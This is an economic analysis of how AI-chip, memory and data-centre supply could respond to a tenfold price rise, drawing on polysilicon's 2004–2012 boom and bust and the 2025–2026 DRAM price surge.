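# How fast chip foundries and data centres could expand if prices rose tenfold

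## The question, the supply chain and the arithmetic of bottlenecks

AI chips are processors specialised for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of them, and TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, fabricates nearly all of them. A foundry makes chips to other firms' designs. The chips go into data centres, which need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Leaders at most of the major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. If buyers began offering ten times as much and kept doing so, how much more could chip factories and data-centre builders produce after one, five and ten years, and what would limit them?

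People who forecast AI ask how fast chip foundries and data centres could expand because demand for computing could jump much faster than anyone can build factories. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that if a chip costs about $2 an hour to run but does the work of a human knowledge worker, it could bring in $20 or even $200 an hour, and trillions of dollars would flow into chip production. More chips would earn more revenue, which would pay for still more chips. The speed of this loop depends on supply. If a tenfold price rise led to ten times as many chips within two years, the AI workforce could grow about as fast. If it led to 20% more, most of the money would go to whoever already owns chips and factories, and AI would have to grow through better software instead. 80,000 Hours concedes in a note that scaling gets harder as the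 quantities get larger. For example, AI data centres use about 1% of electricity today, and seven annual doublings would take their use above all current generation.

### From order to use

TSMC prints the circuits of AI processors onto silicon wafers in a fab (a chip factory), using extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each wafer yields a few dozen logic dies, the parts that do the computing. Meanwhile, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. These stacks sit beside the processor and feed it data. TSMC then joins the dies and memory stacks into one package, using a process called CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fabricates the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before, so the memory must also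 be ready by the time packaging starts.

After that, other firms mount the chips on boards and in server racks, and the data centre's owner installs and connects them. Epoch AI puts the gap between delivery and use at one to two quarters. In total, a die that TSMC finishes today is in use seven to ten months later, not counting the time its wafer spent in the fab. Even if TSMC made more dies from the first day of a price rise, only the extra dies from the first two to five months would be running by the end of the one-year horizon.

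The chips also need data centres and power. Each draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and the servers, network and cooling around it roughly double that, according to Epoch AI's shipments database, *AI Chip Sales*. A gigawatt of AI capacity (chips and supporting facilities that together draw one billion watts) therefore holds roughly half a million chips. Large cloud companies start work on the power supply long in advance. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors in January 2026 that a customer's customer had planned its current build-out five to six years earlier (quoted in the business newsletter Stratechery).

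These durations all assume that the fab, packaging line and data centre already exist. A new fab typically takes three to five years, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives two to four years, sometimes longer. The estimates may differ because one counts from the decision to invest and the other from the start of construction. A leading-edge fab costs tens of billions of dollars, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), but money helps only so far, because the fab also needs specialised know-how to tune the process until the yield, the share of chips that work, is high enough to be profitable.

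### Which price rises tenfold?

"Prices rise tenfold" can refer to any of several prices in the chip supply chain. It can mean what factories and their suppliers charge, such as TSMC's price for a processed wafer or ASML's price for a machine. It can also mean the price of the finished chip that Nvidia sells, or the hourly rate that a cloud company charges for the use of a chip. These amounts differ so much that a tenfold rise in one may barely change another.

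Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, is a good example because Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks its cost down by component. It assumes a wafer price of $17,000 and 192 gigabytes of memory at about $15 per gigabyte. The two logic dies together cost only $900. The middle column below follows that breakdown. Its memory figure is calculated from the price per gigabyte, and its last component is the remainder. The right-hand column multiplies the wafer price by ten and leaves all other prices unchanged.

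| Part of one B200 | Cost now | Cost with wafers at ten times the price |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | $900 | $9,000 |
| HBM | $2,900 | $2,900 |
| Packaging | $1,100 | $1,100 |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 | $3,100 |
| Board, power delivery, assembly and testing | $500 | $500 |
| Total | $6,400 | $16,600 |

The losses rise because when a package fails its test, its dies and memory are lost too, so each failure costs more when the dies are more expensive. This is the least certain line, with Epoch AI's range for it today running from $420 to $1,700. The tenfold wafer price adds about $10,200 in total to the cost of the chip. Buyers reportedly pay $30,000 to $40,000 for a B200, so they would pay between a quarter and a third more if Nvidia passed on the full increase. A tenfold increase in the price of the chip itself would add about $315,000.

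Nvidia might not need to pass on any of the increase. At a selling price of $35,000 per chip, it could pay TSMC ten times as much per wafer and still keep about half the price as gross profit. In practice it would keep somewhat less, because it sells most of these chips inside larger systems at lower margins. Wafers are also a small part of the industry's spending on AI. Epoch AI puts spending on components for AI chips at $52 billion in 2025, and logic dies made up about 13% of it in the last quarter and memory 63%. Ten times the wafer price would have added roughly $60 billion to that year's bill, while CNAS reports that five large American technology companies planned capital expenditure of almost $700 billion for 2026. Epoch AI notes that the component bill excludes servers, networking, cooling, buildings and power, so wafers are an even smaller share of what a working data centre costs.

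So AI companies could afford a tenfold wafer price. It is less clear that a tenfold rise in chip prices would ever raise wafer prices tenfold, because TSMC does not sell to the highest bidder. According to CNAS, it holds capacity for customers with long records of reliable demand, such as Apple, even when they pay less, and it reportedly turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and Broadcom. An extra wafer is also already very profitable. TSMC (2026) reported a gross margin of 66.2% for the first quarter, which means that its revenue was about three times its direct production costs. The main obstacle to building more fabs is doubt about whether the demand will last, rather than today's margin.

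Rental prices move fastest, and owners of existing chips benefit from a rise at once. Nvidia's H100, the industry's benchmark chip, cost $34,000 at launch. Rented out around the clock at $2 an hour, it earns back that price in just under two years, before electricity and other costs. At $20 an hour it takes about ten weeks. A buyer who expected the higher rate to last even one year would pay several times the old price for the chip, but a fab that opens in four years gains nothing from a price spike that lasts only one. The decision to build a fab therefore depends on the price its owners expect over the life of the plant.

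### How strongly output responds

Economists call the strength of the response the supply elasticity. For large changes it is best to compute it with logarithms, over a stated period:

elasticity = ln(output ratio) ÷ ln(price ratio)

If the price rises tenfold and output doubles, the elasticity is ln 2 ÷ ln 10, or 0.30. It is 0.08 if output rises by a fifth, 0.70 if output rises fivefold and 1 if output rises tenfold. Plain percentages would mislead here because the result depends on how many steps the rise is divided into. A price rise of 900% and an output rise of 100% give a ratio of 0.11 if taken in one step, but the ratio changes if the same rise is split into two. With logarithms, two steps with an elasticity of 0.30 each give 0.30 overall.

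An elasticity is also specific to one price. If chip prices rise tenfold, TSMC raises its wafer price by only 30%, and wafer output doubles, the elasticity of output is 0.30 with respect to the chip price and 2.6 with respect to the wafer price. Both numbers are correct, but a forecaster who applied 2.6 to the tenfold rise in chip prices would expect output to grow about 400-fold.

The value rises with the time that producers have, because fewer things stay fixed. In the first months they can only run existing lines harder, as TSMC has already done. CNAS reports that TSMC's 3 nm lines, which make the most advanced AI chips, ran at around 70% of capacity in early 2025 and near or above 100% from late that year, partly because the company put off maintenance. Going from 70% to 100% raises output by about 40%, but TSMC can do it only once. Within a year or two producers can add machines where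 there is clean-room space left. New fabs start adding output sometime between the second year and the fifth. Over ten years the suppliers of the machines can build new plants of their own, new firms can learn the trade, and a second round of fabs can follow the first.

If producers could copy their factories without limit at constant cost, the long-run elasticity of supply would be infinite, and a tenfold price rise would attract new capacity until the price fell back. A price that stays at ten times its old level for a decade therefore implies either that demand keeps outrunning the new supply or that some input is hard to copy even over ten years.

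### The scarcest input sets the total

Every finished AI chip needs logic dies, memory and packaging, and to be of use it needs a server, a building and power. If each input is counted by the number of working chips it would suffice for, then

output = min(logic, HBM, packaging, servers, buildings, power)

The smallest of these is the bottleneck, and more of any other input does not increase output. Epoch AI writes that chip production "scales only as fast as the slowest link".

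Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM, but only about 12% of advanced logic production (the 3 to 5 nm processes), most of which went into phones and other products. If their output that year is set at 100, buying every advanced wafer would have given them enough logic for about 830. But the world's entire supply of packaging would have been enough for at most 110, and so would its supply of HBM. Outbidding other buyers for existing capacity could therefore have raised their output by only about a tenth.

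By 2026 logic had much less slack than the 12% figure suggests. That figure combines several processes, but the newest AI chips need 3 nm in particular. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video's hardware needs, predicts that the move to 3 nm will raise AI's share of advanced logic considerably. CNAS found in May that logic wafers and memory had become the tightest constraints, whereas in 2024 and 2025 companies had most often lacked power for their data centres. Wei did not expect supply to catch up with demand until 2027.

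A single company can increase its chip supply more easily than the whole industry can, because it can take chips from its rivals. This is partly why Bengio and colleagues judged that chip production was unlikely to stop the largest training runs from growing at their current rate until 2030. They cite an estimate that one company may hold between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any time. But that estimate only concerns one company's share, and gives no reason to expect a larger total.

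Under the minimum rule, the scarcest input limits how much chip output can respond to price. Suppose a tenfold price let TSMC triple its packaging within two years, while HBM output rose by half. If both were equally scarce at the start, chip output would also rise by half, an elasticity of 0.18, and three-quarters of the added packaging capacity would be wasted or, more likely, never built. Producers watch one another for this reason. CNAS describes the same effect between chips and electricity, where a company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips, which weakens the case for building fabs. Higher chip prices also fail to reach every supplier, because only the owner of the scarce input can charge more.

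The rule holds strictly only when the design is fixed. Given a few years, engineers can put less memory on a chip or use an older process, and memory makers can convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, although a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. These substitutions raise the minimum somewhat, but they reduce performance or take supply from other products, so they can't replace new capacity.

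### New chips, installed chips and growth already under way

Forecasters of AI usually care about the computing power in use, which is a stock, whereas fabs produce a flow. The link between them is simple bookkeeping:

stock at year's end = stock at the start + chips added − chips retired

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, or the computing power of 20 million H100s. The stock had tripled within the year, so about 13 million of them were new. If sales had stayed at 13 million in 2026, the stock would have reached 33 million. If a price rise had doubled sales from the first day of 2026, the stock would have reached 46 million by the end of the year, only about 40% more.

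Retirements hardly affect the stock of chips while sales grow this fast, because the last two years of shipments would make up most of the stock even if chips lasted for ever. Epoch AI therefore leaves retirements out of its count. Over ten years, however, they matter a lot. 80,000 Hours estimates that chips last four to six years, though the figure is disputed. If chips last five years and sales are constant, the stock levels off at five years' output, and any extra chips made in the first years after the price rise have been scrapped by year ten.

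AI chip sales are already growing quickly, so any estimate of the effect of higher prices has to exclude growth that would happen anyway. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. The output ratio in the elasticity formula must therefore be output after the price rise divided by what output would have been at the same date without it. For example, if sales tripled in the year after a tenfold price rise but would have grown 2.5-fold anyway, the price rise increased them by only a fifth, and the elasticity is 0.08. Comparing sales with the previous year's would instead give 0.48.

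Part of the growth comes from better chips, which doesn't require more factories. Epoch AI finds that performance per chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If that trend holds for the chips now on sale, the number of chips must grow about 1.6-fold to account for the 2.5-fold growth in computing power. The split between better chips and more chips varies from quarter to quarter. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of findings, records that shipments of Google's TPU chips by its partner Broadcom rose by about 65% in units and doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. Some gains per chip also require more memory production. A B200 outperforms an H100 partly because it carries 2.4 times as much HBM.

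The growth that is "happening anyway" is partly a response to price. CNAS reports that an H100 cost more to rent in spring 2026 than several years earlier, and TSMC and the memory makers were investing more aggressively after cutting back in 2023 and 2024. Some of the fabs that open in 2028 will exist because of those prices. A forecaster who treats all of that expansion as independent of price will therefore underestimate the elasticity. The error grows with the forecast horizon, because more of the baseline capacity dates from after the boom began.

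## Polysilicon, 2004 to 2012: a tenfold price rise from start to finish

Polysilicon is the highly purified silicon used to make chip wafers and most solar cells. Its spot price rose more than tenfold between 2003 and 2008, then fell below its 2003 level by 2012. The industry was small and concentrated, with only 11 plants worldwide in 2004, according to Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Market Analysis*. Plants were expensive and slow to build. Output eventually grew about ninefold, but it grew very little in the first year.

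Most producers use the Siemens process, which Sun & Wind Energy's *Full steam ahead* (2006) describes. They turn cruder silicon into a volatile liquid called trichlorosilane, distil it, and then grow pure silicon from the vapour on thin rods heated to more than 1,000 °C.

### The price and output record

Until the early 2000s, chipmakers bought most of the world's polysilicon, a fairly steady 20,000 to 25,000 tonnes a year according to pv magazine's *What's next for polysilicon?* (2021). On 1 January 2004, Germany sharply raised the price it guaranteed for solar electricity. Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Price Trend* (2025) records that German solar installations more than quadrupled that year and world installations rose by 90%. Demand for chip wafers also grew by 23%, so little spare silicon was left for solar.

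| Year | Average spot price per kg | World output, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $28 | no figure |
| 2004 | $45 | no figure |
| 2005 | $115 | 26,000 |
| 2006 | $250 | 29,000 (forecast) |
| 2007 | $330 | no figure |
| 2008 | $360 | about 48,000 |
| 2009 | $80 | no figure |
| 2010 | $60 | 130,000 to 150,000 |
| 2011 | $56 | 255,000 |
| 2012 | $22 | 235,000 |

The prices are Bernreuter Research's averages, but the output figures come from several sources. Those for 2005 and 2006 are estimates by SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's association, reported in Silicon Semiconductor. For 2008, Solar Power Management's *SEMI See Polysilicon Growth* gives shipments of 43,901 tonnes. SEMI probably missed most Chinese output, so the table adds 4,515 tonnes for China, from Zhang's *2012 – A Hard Year for China’s Polysilicon Industry* (2013). For 2010, PV Tech gives about 130,000 tonnes, while the national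 shares in Greentech Media imply 150,000.

The last two figures come from Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Industry to Resume Growth in 2013*, which EnergyTrend republished. They look plausible because IEA PVPS, the International Energy Agency's solar programme, lists about 206,000 tonnes of solar-grade silicon from the five main producing countries in 2011, before counting chip-grade silicon and smaller producers.

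Spot prices exaggerate what producers earned, because panel makers paid mostly contract prices, as MIT Technology Review's *Solar Costs Heading Down* (2008) notes. In 2006 some spot buyers paid up to $330 a kilogram, while Sun & Wind Energy found contracts of up to ten years at $50 to $80. Contract prices caught up later, rising from $40 in 2004 to more than $200 by 2008, according to pv magazine.

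The solar industry could hardly have paid the spot price for all its silicon. Solar cells needed about 10 grams of silicon per watt in 2006, so at $250 a kilogram the silicon alone cost $2.50 per watt, while finished panels sold for about $4.35. Firms paid that much for their last few tonnes because their factories would otherwise have sat idle. Lux Research estimates that the silicon shortage idled 24% of the industry's cell and module capacity in 2007, much as a memory shortage would idle chip packaging lines.

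### Why supply took years to respond

Polysilicon makers had expanded heavily for the chip industry in the 1990s, and the downturn of 1998 left them with excess capacity. Before expanding again, they wanted customers to sign long contracts and pay part of the money up front. Solar firms held back because spot silicon was still cheap, and the bargaining took more than a year. Wacker, a German company that was then the second-largest producer, did not announce its first long-term contracts until April 2005, when the spot price had reached $80.

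Construction then took 18 to 24 months at an existing site. A completely new plant could easily take three years to design, build and bring up to full output. Producers also found ways to get more output from the plants they had. Wacker, for example, raised the target for its next expansion from 9,000 to 10,000 tonnes by optimising its processes.

Customers found larger savings. Within about two years they cut silicon use from 13 to 10 grams per watt, mainly with thinner wafers. They also ran down stocks and bought nearly 4,000 tonnes of scrap from the chip industry in 2007, 60% more than the year before. Some manufacturers expanded thin-film panels, which need no polysilicon. As a result, solar installations grew by 35% in 2005, 19% in 2006 and 62% in 2007, much faster than polysilicon output grew. Designers of AI chips could economise on scarce memory in the same way.

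### New producers

Prepayments also helped new firms to enter. Hoku Scientific, a Hawaiian company that had previously made fuel-cell parts, planned to fund a $250 million plant with loans and customers' prepayments. The established Norwegian producer REC budgeted $600 million for a plant making 6,500 tonnes a year. At the average spot price of 2006, such a plant's revenue would match its construction cost in under five months. Even at $65 a kilogram, the middle of the contract range, this would take about a year and a half.

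Chinese firms also entered the market, but their output came late. In 2006 the head of Swiss Wafers said of Chinese polysilicon, "We cannot use this material." China produced 80 tonnes in 2005 and 1,139 in 2007. It still made less than a tenth of the world's total in 2008, but by 2011 it made about a third, or 84,000 tonnes. The South Korean newcomer OCI planned to start with 3,000 tonnes in 2008 and had capacity for 42,000 by the end of 2011, according to Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Manufacturers*. Worldwide, the number of plants rose from 11 in 2004 to 61 in 2010.

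Still, China and South Korea together supplied only a little over half of the growth between 2008 and 2011. Established firms also expanded a great deal. Wacker had capacity for 5,500 tonnes at the end of 2005. It produced 18,100 tonnes in 2009, according to its *General Sector-Specific Conditions*, and sold 38,000 in 2012, according to its *Difficult Market for Photovoltaic Industry*. Its 2012 sales were nearly seven times its 2005 capacity, although competition from entrants may have pushed it to build faster.

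Forecasts of polysilicon supply were too high in the short run and too low in the long run. In 2006 Sun & Wind Energy added up producers' plans and projected a capacity of 48,550 tonnes at the end of 2007 and 87,750 a year later. Actual output in 2008 was about 48,000 tonnes. The magazine expected production of around 90,000 tonnes in 2010, but producers made well over that. THT Research, quoted in PV Tech's *THT Research predicts Chinese polysilicon output to reach 2,000 tons in 2008*, expected Chinese output to reach 7,000 tonnes sometime after 2009. In 2010 it was between 45,000 and 50,000 tonnes. Announced projects were delayed, and forecasters did not yet know about many of the plants that became important later.

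### The elasticity at each horizon

Output in 2005 is a reasonable starting point for the elasticities because the expansions that producers began after the German law had barely had time to open. The spot price averaged $264 from 2005 to 2008, 9.4 times its 2003 level. Contract prices rose about fivefold between 2004 and 2008. The table's baseline is output growth of 5% a year without the price rise, the rate that Sun & Wind Energy expected for the chip industry's demand.

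| Year | Years after 2005 | Output relative to 2005 | Output relative to baseline | Elasticity, spot price | Elasticity, contract price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.06 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 2008 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 2010 | 5 | 5.0–5.8 | 3.9–4.5 | 0.61–0.67 | 0.85–0.94 |
| 2012 | 7 | 9.0 | 6.4 | 0.83 | 1.2 |

The five-year elasticity depends heavily on the starting year. If we count from 2004, when the price began to climb, the five-year point is 2009. Output that year was perhaps 80,000 tonnes, assuming it grew by about the same proportion in 2009 as in 2010, and the elasticity to the spot price falls to about 0.4. The 2012 figure then becomes an eight-year elasticity and stays at about 0.8. The baseline is also a guess. If solar firms would have bought much more silicon even at the old price, and producers would have supplied it, all the elasticities are too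 high.

The later figures are also hard to interpret because the high price lasted only about four years. Investors committed to many of the plants that opened in 2010 and 2011 when the price was near its peak, but by 2009 others were already postponing or abandoning their projects. If the price had stayed high, output in 2012 would probably have been greater.

Costs also fell. Sun & Wind Energy's *Superior top dog* (2010) reports that equipment suppliers expected production costs of $20 a kilogram within five years. No input was scarce enough to keep the price up between 2004 and 2012. By 2012 producers were making nine times as much polysilicon as in 2005 and selling it for less than in 2003, though in many cases at a loss.

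### The bust

The spot price peaked at $475 in spring 2008. That September the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers made it harder to finance solar farms, and Spain's most generous subsidies ended. Spain installed 2.5 gigawatts of solar panels in 2008 but would subsidise only 0.5 gigawatts a year from 2009. By July 2009 the price had fallen 88%, to $55, according to Bernreuter Research's *The crash of the polysilicon price was merely a matter of time*.

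Solar installations then grew by 158% in 2010, and the spot price briefly recovered to $80. But large new plants kept opening. IEA PVPS judged that polysilicon capacity in 2011 was almost double the solar industry's demand. The spot price fell to about $15 in December 2012.

Small Chinese producers suffered most. Of China's 43 polysilicon makers in 2011, 19 could make no more than 1,500 tonnes a year, and plants that small had costs as high as $70 a kilogram, according to Photovoltaics International. By October 2012 only five to seven of the 43 were still active, Zhang found. Larger firms survived, but their revenue or volume fell sharply. Wacker sold 20% more polysilicon in 2012 than in 2011, but its revenue from polysilicon fell 21.5%. OCI was using only 40% of its capacity by the end of 2012, and it cancelled a further 20,000-tonne plant.

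Customers lost money too, because long contracts had shifted part of the risk to them. *The Solar Industry Has Experienced Ups and Downs in The Eight Years*, a history of the solar boom, cites the Chinese panel maker Suntech, which signed a ten-year, $6 billion supply contract with the American producer MEMC. Firms that signed near the peak had agreed to pay far more than the later market price. As the gap between contract and market prices widened in late 2011, the top producers had to renegotiate.

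Investors who remember one bust can be slower to respond to the next boom, as they were in 2004 after the overbuilding of the 1990s. TSMC fears overbuilding for a similar reason, and gas-turbine makers are cautious after their own bust. Wacker opened the last big polysilicon plant outside China in 2016, having decided to build it in 2010. But Chinese firms kept building, with subsidies and cheap electricity, until they made over 90% of the world's polysilicon. After another shortage they overbuilt again. Thunder Said Energy puts world capacity in 2025 at over 3 million tonnes, against production of 1.4 million.

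### How well the comparison fits chips

A polysilicon plant takes about as long to build as a fab, but far more firms could build one. GT Solar and centrotherm sitec competed to sell reactors to newcomers, and the Siemens process, which still produced 88% of output in 2011, was long established. Chinese firms started large-scale production with imported technology. A newcomer to leading-edge chips has to buy its EUV scanners from ASML, learn to achieve a good yield, and spend tens of billions of dollars on a fab, compared with hundreds of millions for a polysilicon plant.

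Polysilicon production was also easier to expand than chip production because the industry was small. World output in 2005 was worth only about $730 million at the 2003 spot price, so the wider chemical and engineering industries could supply the people and equipment for a tenfold expansion without growing much themselves. Chip fabs, however, rely on ASML and other specialised suppliers, which would have to expand along with them.

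Because of these differences, the polysilicon elasticities work better as an upper bound for leading-edge chips than as a forecast. The bound is least reliable in the first year or two, because polysilicon makers spent so long waiting for contracts, and chipmakers who were confident that a tenfold price would last could order equipment sooner. With an elasticity of 0.6 to 0.7 at five years, a tenfold price would raise output to between four and five times its baseline. The bound is more reliable then, because polysilicon reached that level with dozens of new plants and competing equipment suppliers.

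## Memory chips, 2025 and 2026: what soaring prices did to output

Average DRAM prices rose four- to fivefold between mid-2025 and late 2026, mostly because AI companies were buying memory for data centres. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, and in the first year they shipped perhaps 5% more than they would have without the price rise. DRAM is a closer comparison for AI chips than polysilicon is, because DRAM production is nearly as hard to start or expand as leading-edge chip production.

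### Prices and shipments

Large customers buy most of their DRAM at contract prices, which they typically renegotiate every quarter. Forecasters underestimated the surge. In October 2025 the Taiwanese market researcher TrendForce raised its forecast of that quarter's rise in contract prices from 8–13% to 18–23%, in *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025). A month later its forecast was 45–50%, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025).

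Memory makers report changes in their average price and in bits shipped, the industry's measure of volume. The table below shows these changes from the previous quarter. Micron's figures come from its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) and *MU Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026). SK Hynix's come from a transcript of its October results call, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), and Samsung's from a similar transcript, *三星电子财报会实录* (东方财富网, 2026).

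| Period | Maker | Average DRAM price | DRAM bits shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sep–Nov 2025 | Micron | about +20% | up slightly |
| Dec 2025–Feb 2026 | Micron | about +70% (estimate) | up about 2% (assumed) |
| Mar–May 2026 | Micron | low 60s % | low single digits % |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | SK Hynix | high 20s % | about +10% |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | Samsung | +20% | low to mid single digits % |
| Oct–Dec 2026 (company forecast) | SK Hynix | no figure | mid-20s % |
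| Oct–Dec 2026 (company forecast) | Samsung | no figure | +15–20% |

The winter estimate for Micron is based on its DRAM revenue, which rose about 74%. Together, the three Micron rows imply that its average price more than tripled in nine months while its shipments grew by perhaps 6%. Its total revenue then rose another 31% in June to August, to $54.2 billion according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). By late summer, the price was therefore probably about four times its mid-2025 level.

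The price of ordinary DRAM rose faster than these averages, which include HBM that Micron had already sold at agreed prices for all of 2026. TrendForce forecast rises of 13–18% for the third quarter of 2026 (DRAMeXchange, *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26*, 2026) and 10–15% for the fourth (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). But press reports that TrendForce cited in October put the rises at about 80% for the second quarter, 40% for the third and 20% for the fourth (东方财富网, *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%*, 2026). Filling the gaps with Micron's price rises puts the contract price of ordinary DRAM at the end of 2026 between 5 and 7.5 times its mid-2025 level.

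Micron's average price for NAND flash, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives, had risen almost fourfold by spring 2026. HBM prices rose much less. TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest generation, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. That is 1.6 to 2.9 times the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI assumed for the B200's older HBM, though part of the increase reflects a better product. At the forecast prices, the B200's 192 gigabytes would cost between $4,600 and $8,400 instead of $2,900.

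### Why output lagged

Memory makers had cut investment after the slump of 2022 and 2023, so they had few empty clean rooms when demand jumped. A clean room, the filtered hall that houses a fab's machines, is the slowest part of a memory fab to add. Micron told investors in December 2025 that clean rooms were taking longer to build everywhere. By June 2026 it was also blaming permits, energy infrastructure and a shortage of skilled construction workers, and it could not say when supply would catch up.

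Memory makers had enough money to expand faster. From March to May 2026, Micron's operations brought in $25.4 billion in cash, and it spent $7.1 billion on buildings and equipment. SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Samsung plans to return 90 to 110 trillion won, more than its capital expenditure of 84.4 trillion won.

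I think the three firms could deliberately keep memory scarce in 2028 and later. Those payouts could be read as evidence of this, since each firm profits from the shortage and remembers the last slump, and Micron promises investors that it will stay "disciplined". But deliberate restraint explains little of the first year's shortage, because a fab that Micron had ordered in autumn 2025 would still have been under construction in autumn 2026. The firms also raised their spending. Samsung's capital expenditure in 2026 is 60% higher than in 2025, and Micron raised its plan for its 2026 financial year from $18 billion to about $27 billion, with more than $40 billion to follow in 2027.

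### The quick responses

The makers had few idle machines to restart. Samsung's memory lines ran for 100% of their available hours from January to September 2026 (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증*). Selling from stock also added little supply. Micron's inventory fell only from 126 days in November 2025 to 120 in May 2026, although its DRAM stocks were tighter than that.

The makers also converted some of their NAND clean-room space to DRAM. This made NAND scarcer, and Micron's NAND price rose by more than 80% in one quarter, so the makers had less reason to convert more space. Micron bought an existing fab in Tongluo, Taiwan, for extra space, but it expects no meaningful shipments from there until mid-2027.

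Most of Micron's DRAM growth in 2026 came from 1-gamma, a denser process that puts more bits on each wafer. Micron expected 1-gamma to supply most of its bits in the second half of the year. But the process had reached mature yields by September 2025, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), so much of this growth would have come without the surge in prices. High prices let Micron install machines sooner, but its next process won't reach volume production until the second half of 2027. Each new process also adds fewer bits than the one before. SK Hynix's managers warned in October that more investment and fabs would not automatically increase supply.

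### Moving wafers between ordinary DRAM and HBM

Makers can also switch wafers between ordinary DRAM and HBM. Micron said in December 2025 that a gigabyte of HBM takes three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of DDR5, the current standard type of ordinary DRAM.

This is partly because an HBM die needs room for the many vertical connections through the stack, so less of its area stores data. Stacking also wastes good dies, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer in a twelve-layer stack has a 98% chance of working, only 78% of the stacks work. The ratio is rising towards four because newer generations are harder to make. Samsung expects its next two generations, HBM4E and HBM5, to have larger dies and more layers of metal wiring, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*.

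Suppose makers use 80 of every 100 wafers for ordinary DRAM and 20 for HBM. If one HBM wafer yields one unit of output, an ordinary wafer yields three. The makers then move 10 wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM.

| | Units before | Units after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRAM | 240 | 210 | −12.5% |
| HBM | 20 | 30 | +50% |
| Total | 260 | 240 | −8% |

At a ratio of four, the percentage change in each product's output is the same as before, but total output falls by 9%. Moving 10 wafers the other way would halve HBM output and raise ordinary DRAM output by an eighth. If the ratio rises from three to four, the makers need almost seven more wafers to keep HBM output constant.

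The surge in ordinary DRAM prices gave makers a reason to move wafers out of HBM. A wafer of HBM earns as much as a wafer of DDR5 only if HBM sells for three times as much per gigabyte. HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, used to sell for four to five times as much as server DDR5, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) reports that the two sold at nearly the same price by the second quarter of 2026. At that price, a wafer of HBM earned only about a third as much as a wafer of DDR5.

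TrendForce reported that some makers shifted capacity towards DDR5. According to MarketBeat, Micron said it does not "jerk around" its allocations on price alone. It had also already committed its HBM volumes for the year. SK Hynix has since agreed HBM prices for 2027 that it expects will close much of the gap in profitability. AI companies therefore have to pay more for HBM, partly to keep makers from using the wafers for other products.

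Chip designers have begun to use high-bandwidth memory more sparingly. Nvidia reportedly plans to replace some of its twelve-layer stacks with eight-layer ones, and SK Hynix's managers described such changes as a way to build more AI chips from a limited supply of memory. The same number of memory dies makes 50% more eight-layer stacks, though each stack holds less and needs its own base die.

### Who gave way

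Buyers of phones and PCs gave up the most. At the end of 2025, Micron estimated that PC sales had grown by a high single-digit percentage that year. By June 2026, it expected both PC and phone sales to fall in 2026. Its phone and PC business shipped fewer bits in March to May than in the previous quarter but brought in 49% more revenue. In the following quarter, it was the only Micron business to ship less memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*.

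In July, TrendForce said these customers were reaching the limit of what they could afford. According to *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026), phone makers had used up their cheaper stocks by October and were still cutting production, while the memory makers kept moving capacity to servers. Buyers of older DRAM for televisions and network equipment had to turn to smaller Taiwanese producers, whose new fabs were still under construction (TrendForce, *DRAM Market Bulletin*, 2026).

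The supply of memory to data centres therefore grew much faster than total output. Micron expects data centres to buy more than twice as many DRAM and NAND bits in 2026 as in 2024. Total DRAM shipments will have grown by only about half over the same two years. SK Hynix's shipments of server DDR5 rose more than 40% in the third quarter of 2026, while its total DRAM shipments rose 10%.

Even so, data centres ran short of memory. Micron said in its *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026) that the shortage was holding back sales of both AI and ordinary servers. Customers responded by putting less memory in each server than they had planned, which let them build more servers.

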